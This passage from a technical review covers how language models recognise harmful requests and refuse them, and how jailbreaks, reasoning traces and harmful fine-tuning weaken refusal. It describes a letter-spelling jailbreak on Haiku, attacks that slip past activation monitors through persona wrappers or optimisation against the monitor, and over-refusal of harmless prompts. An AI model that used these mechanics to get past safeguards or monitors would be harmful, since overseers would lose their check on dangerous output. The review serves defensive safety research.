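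Anthropic traced which internal *features* (interpretable parts of the activations) contributed to each word, and found that Haiku had worked out the letters separately and had no internal representation of "bomb" until it had written the word. The transcript alone makes it look as if the model recognised what it was doing. The table compares the strength of the relevant features with their strength when someone asks directly how to make a bomb.

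| Point in the reply | Relevant features | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the first word | Two features for harm or refusal at about 2% | Spelled out the word |
| After writing "BOMB" | Two features for harm or refusal at about 30% and 10% | Carried on |
| After "To make a bomb" | "Making a bomb" features at about 80% | Had about a 5% chance of starting to refuse |
| After naming one ingredient | | Almost always kept listing until the clause or sentence ended |
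| Start of the next sentence | Harmful-request features promoted a change of course | Refused |

By the definitions used here, this is a recognition failure. The end of the user's message held almost no sign of harm, so there was nothing to transfer. After Haiku wrote the word, it represented "bomb" in one place and a request for instructions in another, and it seems not to have combined them until it restated the request in its own words. Artificially activating a "make a bomb" feature on the written word could make Haiku refuse immediately. Activating more general bomb features raised the chance of refusal to 6% at most.

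The case resembles a forced opening only after that point. The model had by then recognised the request as harmful, but it was in the middle of a sentence and continued until it reached a grammatical place to stop. When Anthropic asked for a reply without punctuation, the jailbreak worked somewhat better. The harm signals that Chua and colleagues found in replies to jailbreaks could have arisen in the same way, with the model recognising the harm from its own text.

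This is one prompt, and slight variations of it led Haiku to refuse sooner. Anthropic's method also doesn't explain why attention goes where it does, which matters because the intervention worked only when the attention patterns were free to change.

The pressure to continue can also keep a model refusing when it should help. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe preliminary experiments in which they spelled out "bomb" with spaces between the letters and asked Haiku how to *detect* one. It refused, saying that it doesn't give advice about creating explosives. Their tracing suggests that once the reply had opened with "I do not provide", the model had to finish the sentence with something harmful, and making bombs was a plausible candidate. When they suppressed the features for refusing, the sentence ended with "bomb detection" instead.

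## What changes when a model reasons before it answers?

A *reasoning model* writes a chain of thought, or *trace*, before its final answer. The trace begins right after the template tokens that follow the user's message, where a chat model would begin its reply. The answer begins after a second set of fixed tokens, which closes the trace. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that refusal could be determined at the start of the trace, at the start of the answer, or anywhere in between.

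Thousands of tokens may separate the start of the reasoning trace from the start of the answer. When the answer begins, attention heads can still read the vectors at the harmful words directly, but the trace can also carry the information in writing. Once the model has written that a request is illegal, every later position can attend to that sentence. The trace can also contain reasons to comply, so the model has more chances to switch between refusing and complying.

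A model's activations can reveal that a request is harmful before the model begins to reason. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested a detector that reads Qwen3-8B's activations on the prompt. Its accuracy score was on average only 1.3 points lower with reasoning switched on than with it off. Most evidence about what happens next comes from open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, partly because companies don't release the unaltered reasoning of their commercial models.

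### The refusal cliff

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal from the last layer's vector at the final token before the answer. The 256 training examples were harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. The probe was right on over 95% of held-out examples. They then applied the probe to every token from the start of the request to the end of the reasoning.

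Several of the models often answer harmful requests, including small Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek *distilled* from DeepSeek-R1 by training them to imitate the larger model's reasoning. In these models, the refusal score rose, levelled off at about the same level as in safer models of the same family, and then fell sharply at the tokens that close the reasoning. The researchers call this drop the *refusal cliff*. Phi and Qwen3 reasoning models, which refuse more reliably, showed little or no cliff.

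To find the cause, the team ran the probe separately on each attention head's output at the cliff. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. Switching off about 3% of heads cut the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. The baseline was about 32% for the distilled models on one set of plain harmful requests. The paper reports no comparison with random heads, and it warns that removing heads can harm other abilities and that the rest of the network may compensate.

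Any accurate refusal probe should give a low score just before a harmful answer, so the high score during the reasoning is the more interesting result. Yin, Leong and colleagues take the high score to mean that the model intends to refuse. But the probe was trained only on closing tokens, from examples in which harm and refusal always occurred together. In the middle of a trace about stolen credit cards, it may be detecting the subject rather than an intention to refuse. Part of the sharp drop in score could then come from moving from tokens about the crime to tokens that are the same for every request. A probe trained only on harmful requests, some refused and some answered, would be a better test.

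### How the cliff compares with the loss in chat models

Leong also led the earlier study that found chat models rely heavily on template tokens when they refuse. The cliff appears at template tokens too, but the resemblance to jailbroken chat models is limited.

| | Chat model under a jailbreak | Distilled reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the failure | Text added to the prompt | A plain harmful request can be enough |
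| Where the reading is high | On the request, for harm | During the reasoning, for refusal |
| Where the reading is low | Template tokens after the message | Template tokens that close the reasoning |
| Heads that work against refusal | Mostly in the first layers, in one study of two Llama models | Mostly in deeper layers |

The cliff is also hard to classify because it is unclear what the probe detects during the reasoning. If it detects harm, the cliff looks like a transfer failure at the start of the answer. If it detects an intention to refuse, the model had already gone from recognising harm to intending to refuse, and then dropped that intention, which is closer to an override.

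Work on newer models suggests that refusal normally forms as the answer begins. Weng and colleagues studied six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models and found that harmfulness could be detected throughout the reasoning, though less clearly in the middle. They also measured how much more the MLPs raised the scores of refusing words than those of complying words, then subtracted the same measure for harmless requests. The difference was small at all three points sampled during the reasoning, but its median rose to 16.76 (on a logarithmic scale) at the start of the answer. With reasoning switched off, the median was 13.94.

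A model in the middle of its reasoning isn't about to write "I'm sorry", so a measure based on the next word should be low there. The result is therefore consistent with a high probe score during the trace. It suggests that these models produce most of the push towards refusal words at the start of the answer, whether or not they have reasoned first.

### A second drop, at the first word

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) took refusal directions from ordinary chat models and applied them to R1-distilled models from the same families. On harmful prompts, the two kinds of model had fairly similar readings until the first generated token, where the reasoning model's reading fell while the chat model's stayed high.

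However, the chat models typically begin with an apology, while the distilled models nearly always begin with something like "Okay", even when they go on to refuse. That word may partly explain the drop, as Kwon found for forced openings.

Interventions at the first token are better evidence. Starting the reasoning with a single safety-related word cut harmful answers from 37% to 4% in the distilled Llama model and from 49% to 20% in the distilled Qwen model. Adding the refusal direction at the first token instead cut them to 7% and 15%. So the first word has a large effect on how often these models give harmful answers, but these results don't show that the models had lost a refusal signal.

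The two papers studied some of the same models but found the main drop in the refusal reading at different points. Both could be right if the reading falls at "Okay", recovers while the model discusses the request, and falls again when the reasoning ends. But the papers used different directions to measure refusal, and nobody seems to have plotted both on the same traces.

### How much does the trace decide?

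Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how much the reasoning trace influences the answer in four models. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline requests, they sampled five traces and then five answers from each trace. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). For each request, the researchers compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores with the average standard deviation among answers that share a trace. If half the traces always lead to refusal and half always lead to full compliance, the overall standard deviation is 0.5 and the average within traces is 0.

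| Model | Spread over all answers | Spread with the trace fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this decrease would appear even if the trace had no influence. If one of the 25 answers complies fully and the rest refuse, the overall spread is about 0.20, but the average spread within the five groups is 0.08. This effect could explain part of the decrease in the first three models, but not the fifteenfold drop in GPT-OSS.

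It also can't explain why, for some requests, the model always refuses after some reasoning traces and always complies after others. For one request about identity theft, the distilled Llama model refused every time after three of its traces and complied every time after the other two. The prompt and all the vectors up to the start of the reasoning were the same in each case, so the difference must have come from the words the model happened to write in each trace.

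To find which words determined the outcome, the team took 32 such requests for each of two models, cut the reasoning traces off after each sentence, and let the model continue ten times from there. The outcome was settled gradually in GPT-OSS, but often by the first sentence in the distilled Llama model. On the identity theft request, the average score was 0.98 when the model began by trying to work out how someone might do it, and 0.00 when it began by noting that someone was asking how to do it.

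Both sentences name the crime, so the model hadn't lost track of the topic. The second also presents the task as a person's request, which may prompt a refusal. The same two sentences scored 1.00 and 0.13 in the distilled Qwen model, so both models may have learned the pattern from DeepSeek-R1. The pattern doesn't always hold, since a third opening that also treated the task as the model's own scored only 0.18 in Llama.

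*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) suggests that the reasoning trace plays a smaller role in whether a model refuses. In GPT-OSS, Qwen, Olmo and Phi models, a classifier could predict refusal from the vector at the first token, before any visible reasoning, with about 88% balanced accuracy. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning, and about 74% of the passages that looked like deliberation came when the outcome was already almost fixed.

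The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Yamaguchi and colleagues looked inside the trace only for requests that could go either way, while most requests in a broad test are clear cases. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found a similar result outside safety in *Therefore I am. I Think*. Before a model had written any reasoning, they could often predict whether it would call an external tool. When they reversed the choice by steering, the trace often justified the new choice.

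### Refusal in the activations and in the text

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the activations and the written trace. They took 100 harmful requests that the distilled Llama model had refused and steered the model away from refusal, handling the trace in different ways. The rates under steering vary with the layer.

| Steering during the answer | Trace | Harmful requests answered |
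|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Away from refusal | Original | 39% |
| Away from refusal | None | 70% |
| Away from refusal | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| None | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

The original reasoning trace preserved the refusal in many cases where steering would otherwise have removed it. With the rewritten trace, the model complied about half the time even without steering. Refusal in this model therefore depends on both the activations and the text, so restoring only one may not restore the refusal.

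The 0% baseline is odd because three of the other papers report that the same model gave harmful answers to 32% to 45% of requests from the same benchmark. The scoring or the choice of requests probably differs.

### When the reasoning is empty

Users can switch reasoning off in the Qwen3 models, which leaves the reasoning block in the template empty. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found that all four Qwen3 models they tested gave harmful answers more often with reasoning on. The 32-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 23% of the time with reasoning and 8% without.

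In the 4-billion-parameter model, harmful and harmless requests were easy to tell apart with reasoning on or off. With reasoning off, activations in the empty reasoning block also distinguished requests the model would refuse from ones it would answer, but with reasoning on, these two groups overlapped inside the reasoning trace. But averaging over many reasoning tokens could have hidden a signal present at only a few of them.

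Yan and colleagues also found attention heads that attend strongly to the empty block on harmful requests. Removing these heads lowered the refusal reading more than removing random heads did. The block seems to work like extra template tokens, giving information relevant to refusal a fixed place to collect. They suggest that the heads support refusal by reducing attention to reasoning. But part of the shift in attention is unavoidable, because there is no empty block to attend to when reasoning is on. They also used a probe to measure the effect of removing the heads.

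### Safety behaviour that reasoning training hides

The distilled models can refuse more harmful requests than they usually do. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) showed in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that adding safety reminders or example refusals to the prompt made the models safer. Example refusals cut the distilled Llama model's harmful answers from 33% to 17% on one benchmark and from 29% to 1% on another, but its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 88% to 77%.

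That trade-off led them to suspect that reasoning masks a safety mechanism. To test this, they scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its inputs. They then removed the weights that scored highly on reasoning problems but not on safety examples. Both distilled models then gave clearly fewer harmful answers, while removing a random 20% of weights made no difference. The team also trained small add-on modules to imitate the pruned model's activations on harmful prompts, and report that this restored safe behaviour without the loss in reasoning.

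The random comparison is weaker than it looks, because it didn't spare the safety weights. A fairer comparison would remove random weights only from outside that set. The word "masked" also suggests that the models had a working safety mechanism before their reasoning training, but Li and colleagues say that the R1-distilled models don't come from aligned models. They may have learned to refuse from examples in DeepSeek-R1's traces. The experiments support the narrower claim that the models have an ability to refuse that their usual way of reasoning often fails to trigger.

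### Lost information or a changed decision?

A reasoning model may recognise that a request is harmful and still comply because it loses that information while reasoning, or because its reasoning changes the decision. In the first case, the harmfulness should be hard to detect in the model's internal state by the time the answer begins, and putting that information back should restore refusal. In the second, the harmfulness may still be detectable, and replacing the reasoning with a trace of the same length but with a different argument should change the answer.

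The refusal cliff doesn't settle this, because the probe used to measure it mixes harm with refusal. Yin, Leong and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short made the cliff smaller and refusals more common, but shortening the reasoning removes both tokens and arguments. Long stretches of harmless reasoning can weaken the refusal signal, according to earlier work that Yang, Meier and colleagues cite.

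Other results suggest that the content of reasoning matters separately from its length. Yan and colleagues trained eight models on maths problems with two similarly long versions of the reasoning. One version took shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, and the other had them edited out. Harmful answers became more common in all eight models after training on the shortcuts, but less common in five after training on the edited version. Because training changes the weights, this is only indirect evidence about what happens within a single reasoning trace.

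Reasoning traces often mention the problem with a request. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports that when models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained to reason, 67% of the traces that accompanied harmful answers mentioned safety or ethics. The paper calls this a failure of decision rather than perception. A stock phrase about ethics doesn't prove that the model recognised the harm, but it does show that the topic was still present in its reasoning. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that once a trace turns harmful, the final answer tends to get worse rather than recover.

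Reasoning can also change how harmful a model judges a request to be. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that models trained on harmless reasoning tasks can lower their own estimate of a request's harmfulness as they reason, even without a jailbreak. A reading taken only at the start of the answer would then miss that the model had recognised the harm earlier.

The most direct test of whether arguments in a model's reasoning change its answer used GPT-OSS-20B. Reblitz-Richardson wrote the beginning of the model's analysis. Text that made a harmless request sound suspicious led to refusal in 7 of 7 cases. Text that excused a harmful request led to compliance in 6 of 10 cases that the model otherwise refused, and in 5 of 10 when he repeated the test. As the excuses got stronger, the model's activations moved towards compliance along the refusal direction. But they moved as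 far along about one in five random directions, so they add little evidence beyond the behavioural result.

These samples are small, and the model may have continued the supplied text without being influenced by its argument, as chat models do after a forced opening. Repeating the test with an analysis of the same length, but with no argument for or against complying, would help show whether the argument made a difference.

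## Can training or monitoring close the gap?

If a model has information about a request's harmfulness but doesn't reliably refuse, developers could train it to use that information, or build a monitor that reads the information and acts whether or not the model refuses. Both approaches require the model to have the information. Research on harmful fine-tuning suggests that models often retain it even when the fine-tuning stops them from refusing.

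### Fine-tuning that removes refusals

The harm reading at the end of the instruction barely changed when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. In one sentence of their LessWrong summary, they state the opposite of what the paper reports.

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) found something similar in models that write code. They fine-tuned three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models then complied with 97% to 98% of a set of malicious requests. Yet probes on the late layers still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 97% of the time, about as often as before fine-tuning.

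These probes read the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses its first word. Information that separates harmful from harmless requests had therefore reached that position, so a failure to carry it across the template can't explain the compliance. The model's response to that information had changed. In a wider test on five models, the probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07.

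Tian and colleagues trained new probes for each fine-tuned model, so the high probe score shows only that some direction still separates the two groups, possibly by vocabulary. It doesn't show that the original harm signal survived intact. The harmfulness direction rotated by 54 degrees on average across the five models, and by 72 degrees in the smallest.

Fine-tuning on other data can cause a different failure. After a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on harmful code examples, the probability that it would open with a refusal was still at least 0.3 on all 110 test requests. On 83 of them, it began to refuse and then wrote harmful content, which is an override by the definitions used here. This happened even in 22 of the 32 cases where that probability was above 0.9.

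### Training harm and refusal to rise together

Chua and colleagues built on their map of attacks to develop a repair called HARC, for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling. They reasoned that if the harmfulness and refusal signals always rise together on harmful requests, an attack that suppresses only one of them should no longer work. HARC trains added weights, about 1% of the size of the model, and leaves the original weights unchanged.

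For each harmful request in the training data, let h be the cosine between the vector at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction. Let r be the cosine between the vector at a template token and the refusal direction. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

loss(harmful) = max(0, 0.5 − h) + max(0, 0.5 − r)

Suppose a request has h = 0.4 and r = −0.1, so the model registers harm but has no refusal signal. The first term is 0.1 and the second is 0.6, for a loss of 0.7. If training raises h to 0.5 and r to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.2. Once both cosines reach 0.5, the loss is zero and these terms no longer affect training.

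For harmless requests, the loss is max(0, h) + max(0, r), which pushes any positive signal down to zero. A harmless request with h = 0.1 and r = −0.2 has a loss of 0.1, all of it from the harm signal.

HARC applies the same terms to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply, using directions computed from reply text. Two more terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and penalise changes in how it answers harmless ones. HARC recomputes all the directions every 200 steps because training shifts the model's representations.

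Chua and colleagues compared HARC with six alternatives, including the unmodified model. A language model graded each reply to an attack from 1 (declines) to 5 (fully complies), and they rescaled the average to between 0 and 1. The paper calls this score an attack success rate, but it measures average compliance, not the percentage of attacks that succeed. A model that gave every attack an impartial, general reply, which earns a 2, would score 0.25 even though no attack succeeded.

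| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: harm score | Harmless prompts refused | Capability | Qwen2.5 7B: harm score | Harmless prompts refused | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.668 | 0.632 | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| Training on refusals | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.647 | 0.257 | 33.9% | 0.630 |
| Preference training | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.645 | 0.324 | 16.5% | 0.703 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.666 | 0.509 | 5.7% | 0.701 |
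| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.551 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.462 |
| CAST | 0.355 | 28.3% | 0.559 | 0.589 | 12.6% | 0.698 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.670 | 0.133 | 2.6% | 0.717 |

Preference training teaches the model to prefer the safer of two replies. Circuit Breakers and RepBend train the model to change its activations on harmful requests, while CAST steers it towards refusal during use when a request looks harmful. HARC sometimes has a higher harm score than other methods, but those methods refuse far more harmless prompts.

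HARC also lowered the harm score in two larger models, from 0.618 to 0.064 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 in Qwen2.5 72B. But unnecessary refusals rose. On one test, the share of harmless prompts that Qwen2.5 72B refused went from 2.7% to 14.8%.

### Does HARC need both positions?

Code obfuscation is the reason to train on the reply as well as the prompt. With obfuscated code, the harm signal is close to zero at the end of the instruction and appears only in the reply. Training at the end of the instruction therefore has little signal to strengthen, and a second set of training terms on the reply might catch harm that the first set misses.

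Chua and colleagues tested this by adding the terms one position at a time. The harm scores below are averages across semantic rewriting, persuasion and code obfuscation.

| Terms on top of refusal training | Llama: harm score | Llama: code obfuscation only | Llama: harmless prompts refused | Qwen: harm score | Qwen: code obfuscation only | Qwen: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
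| None | 0.233 | 0.390 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 0.490 | 9.6% |
| Prompt | 0.120 | 0.270 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 0.270 | 5.7% |
| Reply | 0.113 | 0.220 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 0.330 | 10.4% |
| Both | 0.120 | 0.290 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 0.340 | 2.6% |

The results don't support the original argument. In both models, code obfuscation worked better against the version trained at both positions than against either version trained at only one. Adding the second position did reduce unnecessary refusals, by about one prompt in Llama and seven or eight in Qwen compared with the prompt terms alone. These are single training runs, so the Llama difference could easily be due to chance.

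Code obfuscation remains HARC's main weakness. In Llama, the full method lowered the code obfuscation score only from 0.350 to 0.290, while the persuasion score fell from 0.655 to 0.010. After training, obfuscated requests were still grouped with harmless ones in both models. One would expect this if these attacks cause a recognition failure, because strengthening the link between harm and refusal can't help when the model doesn't recognise the harm.

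### Does the repair reveal the cause?

HARC's success does not establish that a weak link between recognising harm and refusing caused the jailbreaks, because its loss never makes refusal depend on harm. The loss adds its two terms, so the push on the refusal signal r does not depend on the harm signal h. The signals rise together because training raises both on the same requests. Training that raised only the refusal signal might work equally well.

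The method also trains the model to write refusals, and this accounts for much of the gain. On the three attacks in the second table, the unmodified Llama model scored 0.492. Refusal training with protection for harmless answers lowered this to 0.233, achieving about 70% of the full method's improvement. In Qwen, it achieved about half. On semantic rewriting in Llama, plain refusal training did slightly better than HARC, scoring 0.047 against 0.060.

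Another problem is that the four attacks in the main comparison don't include persona framing, the attack that looked most like transfer failure in Llama. HARC did move persona prompts towards ordinary harmful requests in the plots of internal activations, but without harm scores for the replies, that doesn't show how often the model now refuses those prompts.

A fairer test would drop the harmfulness terms and keep everything else, or replace the harmfulness direction with a random one. If the harm scores stayed low, the link between harm and refusal would not explain why HARC works. The paper's ablations remove the terms for one position at a time, but always keep harm and refusal together.

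HARC is also easy to undo. Someone who can change the weights can return the Llama model to its original behaviour with about 160 harmful training examples, whereas Circuit Breakers kept some of its effect until about 400. Chua and colleagues suggest that changing only a small part of the model's activations makes HARC fragile but also leaves capability intact.

### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

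Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers. The customer chooses the data, but the company controls the training and can add a safeguard at every step. Tian and colleagues designed SafeHold for this situation. It does not require judging which customer examples are harmful.

The company keeps eight harmful requests and one standard refusal. At each step, SafeHold adds two penalties to the loss on the customer's data:

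total loss = customer loss + 0.6 × anchor + 1.0 × refusal path

The *anchor* compares the model's current probabilities for the first word of its reply with those of the original model. For one request, with p for the current probabilities and q for the original ones, it is:

Σ p(word) × log(p(word) / q(word))

Suppose a response can open in only two ways, by refusing or by agreeing. The original model gave these openings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and after some harmful training they are 0.3 and 0.7. The penalty is 0.3 × log(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed. The *refusal path* penalty trains the model to predict every word of the standard refusal, including the first.

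SafeHold was tested on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using entirely harmful training data. The table shows the average share of malicious-code requests that the models answered. An automated judge counted any reply that engaged with the request as an answer, even if the reply contained no clearly severe harm.

| Training | Malicious requests answered |
|---|---|
| None (original models) | 52.0% |
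| Harmful data, no defence | 95.1% |
| Best earlier defence tested | 47.4% |
| Anchor only | 71.9% |
| Anchor and first word of the refusal | 61.7% |
| Whole refusal only | 43.3% |
| SafeHold (anchor and whole refusal) | 23.1% |

Protecting the first word achieved much less than protecting the whole refusal. This supports Qi and colleagues' argument that safety training shouldn't stop at the first few tokens, and fits the cases where the Qwen model began to refuse and then complied.

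Models defended with SafeHold also answered fewer than half as many malicious requests as the original models. They refused 2.7% of harmless prompts on one test, compared with 4.3% for the originals, and solved slightly more programming problems.

The undefended models refused 59% of those harmless prompts, although they complied with nearly all the malicious ones. This suggests that harmful fine-tuning disrupted how the models decide what to refuse, rather than just making them more compliant.

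The size of SafeHold's advantage may depend on tuning. Halving or doubling the weight on the refusal path made the defence worse, on average, in all five models. In one model, the share of malicious requests answered rose from 35% to 70% with half the weight and to 59% with double the weight. If the researchers chose the weight using the same tests, the results on new models could be weaker.

SafeHold doesn't use a harm reading, but the harmfulness direction rotated by only 20 degrees with it, compared with 54 degrees without it. Training the output can therefore also help preserve the internal representation. SafeHold can't protect a model that people download and fine-tune themselves, because nobody can make them include the extra penalties.

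### Reading the signal from outside

A monitor reads the model's activations and flags requests that appear harmful so the surrounding software can block them, even when the model would comply. Latent Guard works this way, but in Mishra and colleagues' retest it caught fewer disguised harmful requests than most of the models themselves refused. Newer monitors combine readings from many more parts of the network.

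Yin and colleagues, who sorted attention heads by how jailbreaks change them, built a detector from the heads and other components that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. It measures each component's activity along the refusal direction at one position near the end of the prompt. With s for that reading, and μ and σ for its mean and standard deviation on harmless requests, the standardised score is:

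z = (s − μ) / σ

If a component averages 2 on harmless requests with a standard deviation of 0.5, a reading of 3.5 has a z-score of 3. The detector averages the highest z-scores and flags the request if the result passes a threshold. The paper calls it "training-free" because it fits no classifier, but it needs labelled examples to choose the components and set the threshold.

The detector was tested on ten collections of prompts, some of which included jailbreaks. Performance was measured by the *F1 score*, which combines the share of harmful requests a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes. A perfect score is 1. On Llama 3 8B, the detector scored 0.888, compared with 0.797 for the model's own refusals and 0.880 for WildGuard, a separate safety model. On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the detector scored 0.853 and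 the model's refusals scored 0.470.

Refusal-related activations therefore still seem useful for detection when the model doesn't refuse. This fits the finding that jailbreaks leave many components active. It's weaker evidence that those components recognise harm because part of the score may come from the jailbreak text around the request, as with Latent Guard.

The detector wrongly flagged 58% of a set of harmless requests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. Llama 3 8B, the model it monitored, did worse and refused 67%. Both rates would be too high if people often made requests like these.

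### Using every token and every layer

*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor called SIREN. It averages activations over all the tokens of a text, separately at each layer, so it doesn't depend on finding the right token. A probe at each layer picks out the most useful individual numbers, which the researchers call safety neurons, and a small network combines them into one decision.

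Layers that detect harm better get more weight. If f is the F1 score of a layer's probe on validation data, its weight is:

weight = (f − lowest f) / (highest f − lowest f)

If three layers score 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85, their weights are 0, 0.67 and 1. The small network can then adjust how it uses each layer. SIREN trains only 14 million parameters for a model with 4 billion.

SIREN averaged 86.7 out of 100 on seven collections of prompts and replies when used with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 83.4 for a dedicated safety classifier built from the same model. With Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 86.3, compared with 77.0 for Llama Guard 3. But SIREN was trained on examples from the same seven collections, so it may have learned each collection's definition of harm.

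A better test used reasoning traces from a collection that SIREN wasn't trained on. For models of about 8 billion parameters, SIREN beat the safety classifiers by an average of 11.2 points. This suggests that activations hold useful information that generalises beyond the training sets. But it doesn't show that the model recognised harm at the end of the instruction, because SIREN uses all the tokens and learns how to combine them.

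### Steering or a standard refusal?

Once a monitor flags a request, software can send a fixed refusal or steer the model towards refusing. A fixed refusal blocks every flagged request, including those flagged by mistake. Steering could handle these mistakes better, because it might make the model refuse requests it already partly treats as harmful but still let it answer plainly harmless ones.

A September 2026 study, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, compared steering with a fixed refusal on Falcon-Mamba-7B, using the same detector for both. The model refused 46.3% of a set of difficult harmless prompts with steering and 47.5% with the fixed refusal. The paper concludes that steering performs as well as the simpler fixed refusal, but no better.

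The detector made steering more selective. Steering every request cut the success rate of one type of attack from 98% to 5%, but made the model refuse 86% of a set of harmless prompts that sounded alarming. Steering only flagged requests gave the same protection and kept those refusals at 12%, the model's normal rate. The benefit came from knowing when to intervene, and a system that answers flagged requests with a fixed refusal can use that information just as well.

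Steering also failed to stop 30% of role-play attacks, whereas a fixed refusal can't turn into a harmful answer once the detector has flagged a request. Steering too strongly can also make the model write repetitive nonsense. It therefore has little advantage over a fixed refusal as a defence, though it remains useful for testing what a direction does.

### When the requests or the model change

In the same study, detectors trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts flagged every harmless prompt placed in a jailbreak wrapper, in the two transformers tested and in a hybrid model. Adding wrapped harmless prompts to the training data removed the problem in the transformers, but it persisted at one of the two places where the researchers took readings from the hybrid model. Latent Guard's trouble with wrappers may therefore come partly from its training examples, and better data could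 correct that part.

Disguises can also hide attacks from the detector. In RWKV-6, a recurrent model without attention, a persona wrapper cut the detector's hit rate from 100% to zero. Attackers can target the detector as well. Optimising attacks against the whole system on a transformer raised their success rate from 3.7% to 15.3%. In Falcon-Mamba, a similar attack failed to get past the detector on any of 100 prompts.

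Fine-tuning can also make an existing monitor less sensitive. If it rotates the harmfulness direction by 54 degrees, a monitor that keeps using the old direction picks up only about 59% of a separation of the same size, because the cosine of 54 degrees is about 0.59. At 72 degrees it picks up about 31%. Tian and colleagues trained new probes after fine-tuning, so their high probe scores don't show that an existing monitor would keep working. A company that offers fine-tuning would need to recheck its monitor on each customer's model.

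Researchers are also interested in monitors for commercial models such as Google's Gemini. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* cites a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, among related work on classifiers that read internal states. But the experiments described here used open models and prepared sets of prompts, often with as many harmful requests as harmless ones. Harmful requests are probably much rarer in ordinary use, which makes false alarms a bigger problem.

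In one test on a type of harm absent from its training examples, a detector in the September study caught 74.2% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a million requests would produce 742 correct flags and 49,950 false alarms at those rates, so fewer than 2% of flagged requests would be harmful. Refusing every flagged request would block many legitimate users. It would be more practical to send flagged requests to a slower, more accurate check, although that check couldn't catch the 258 harmful requests the detector missed.
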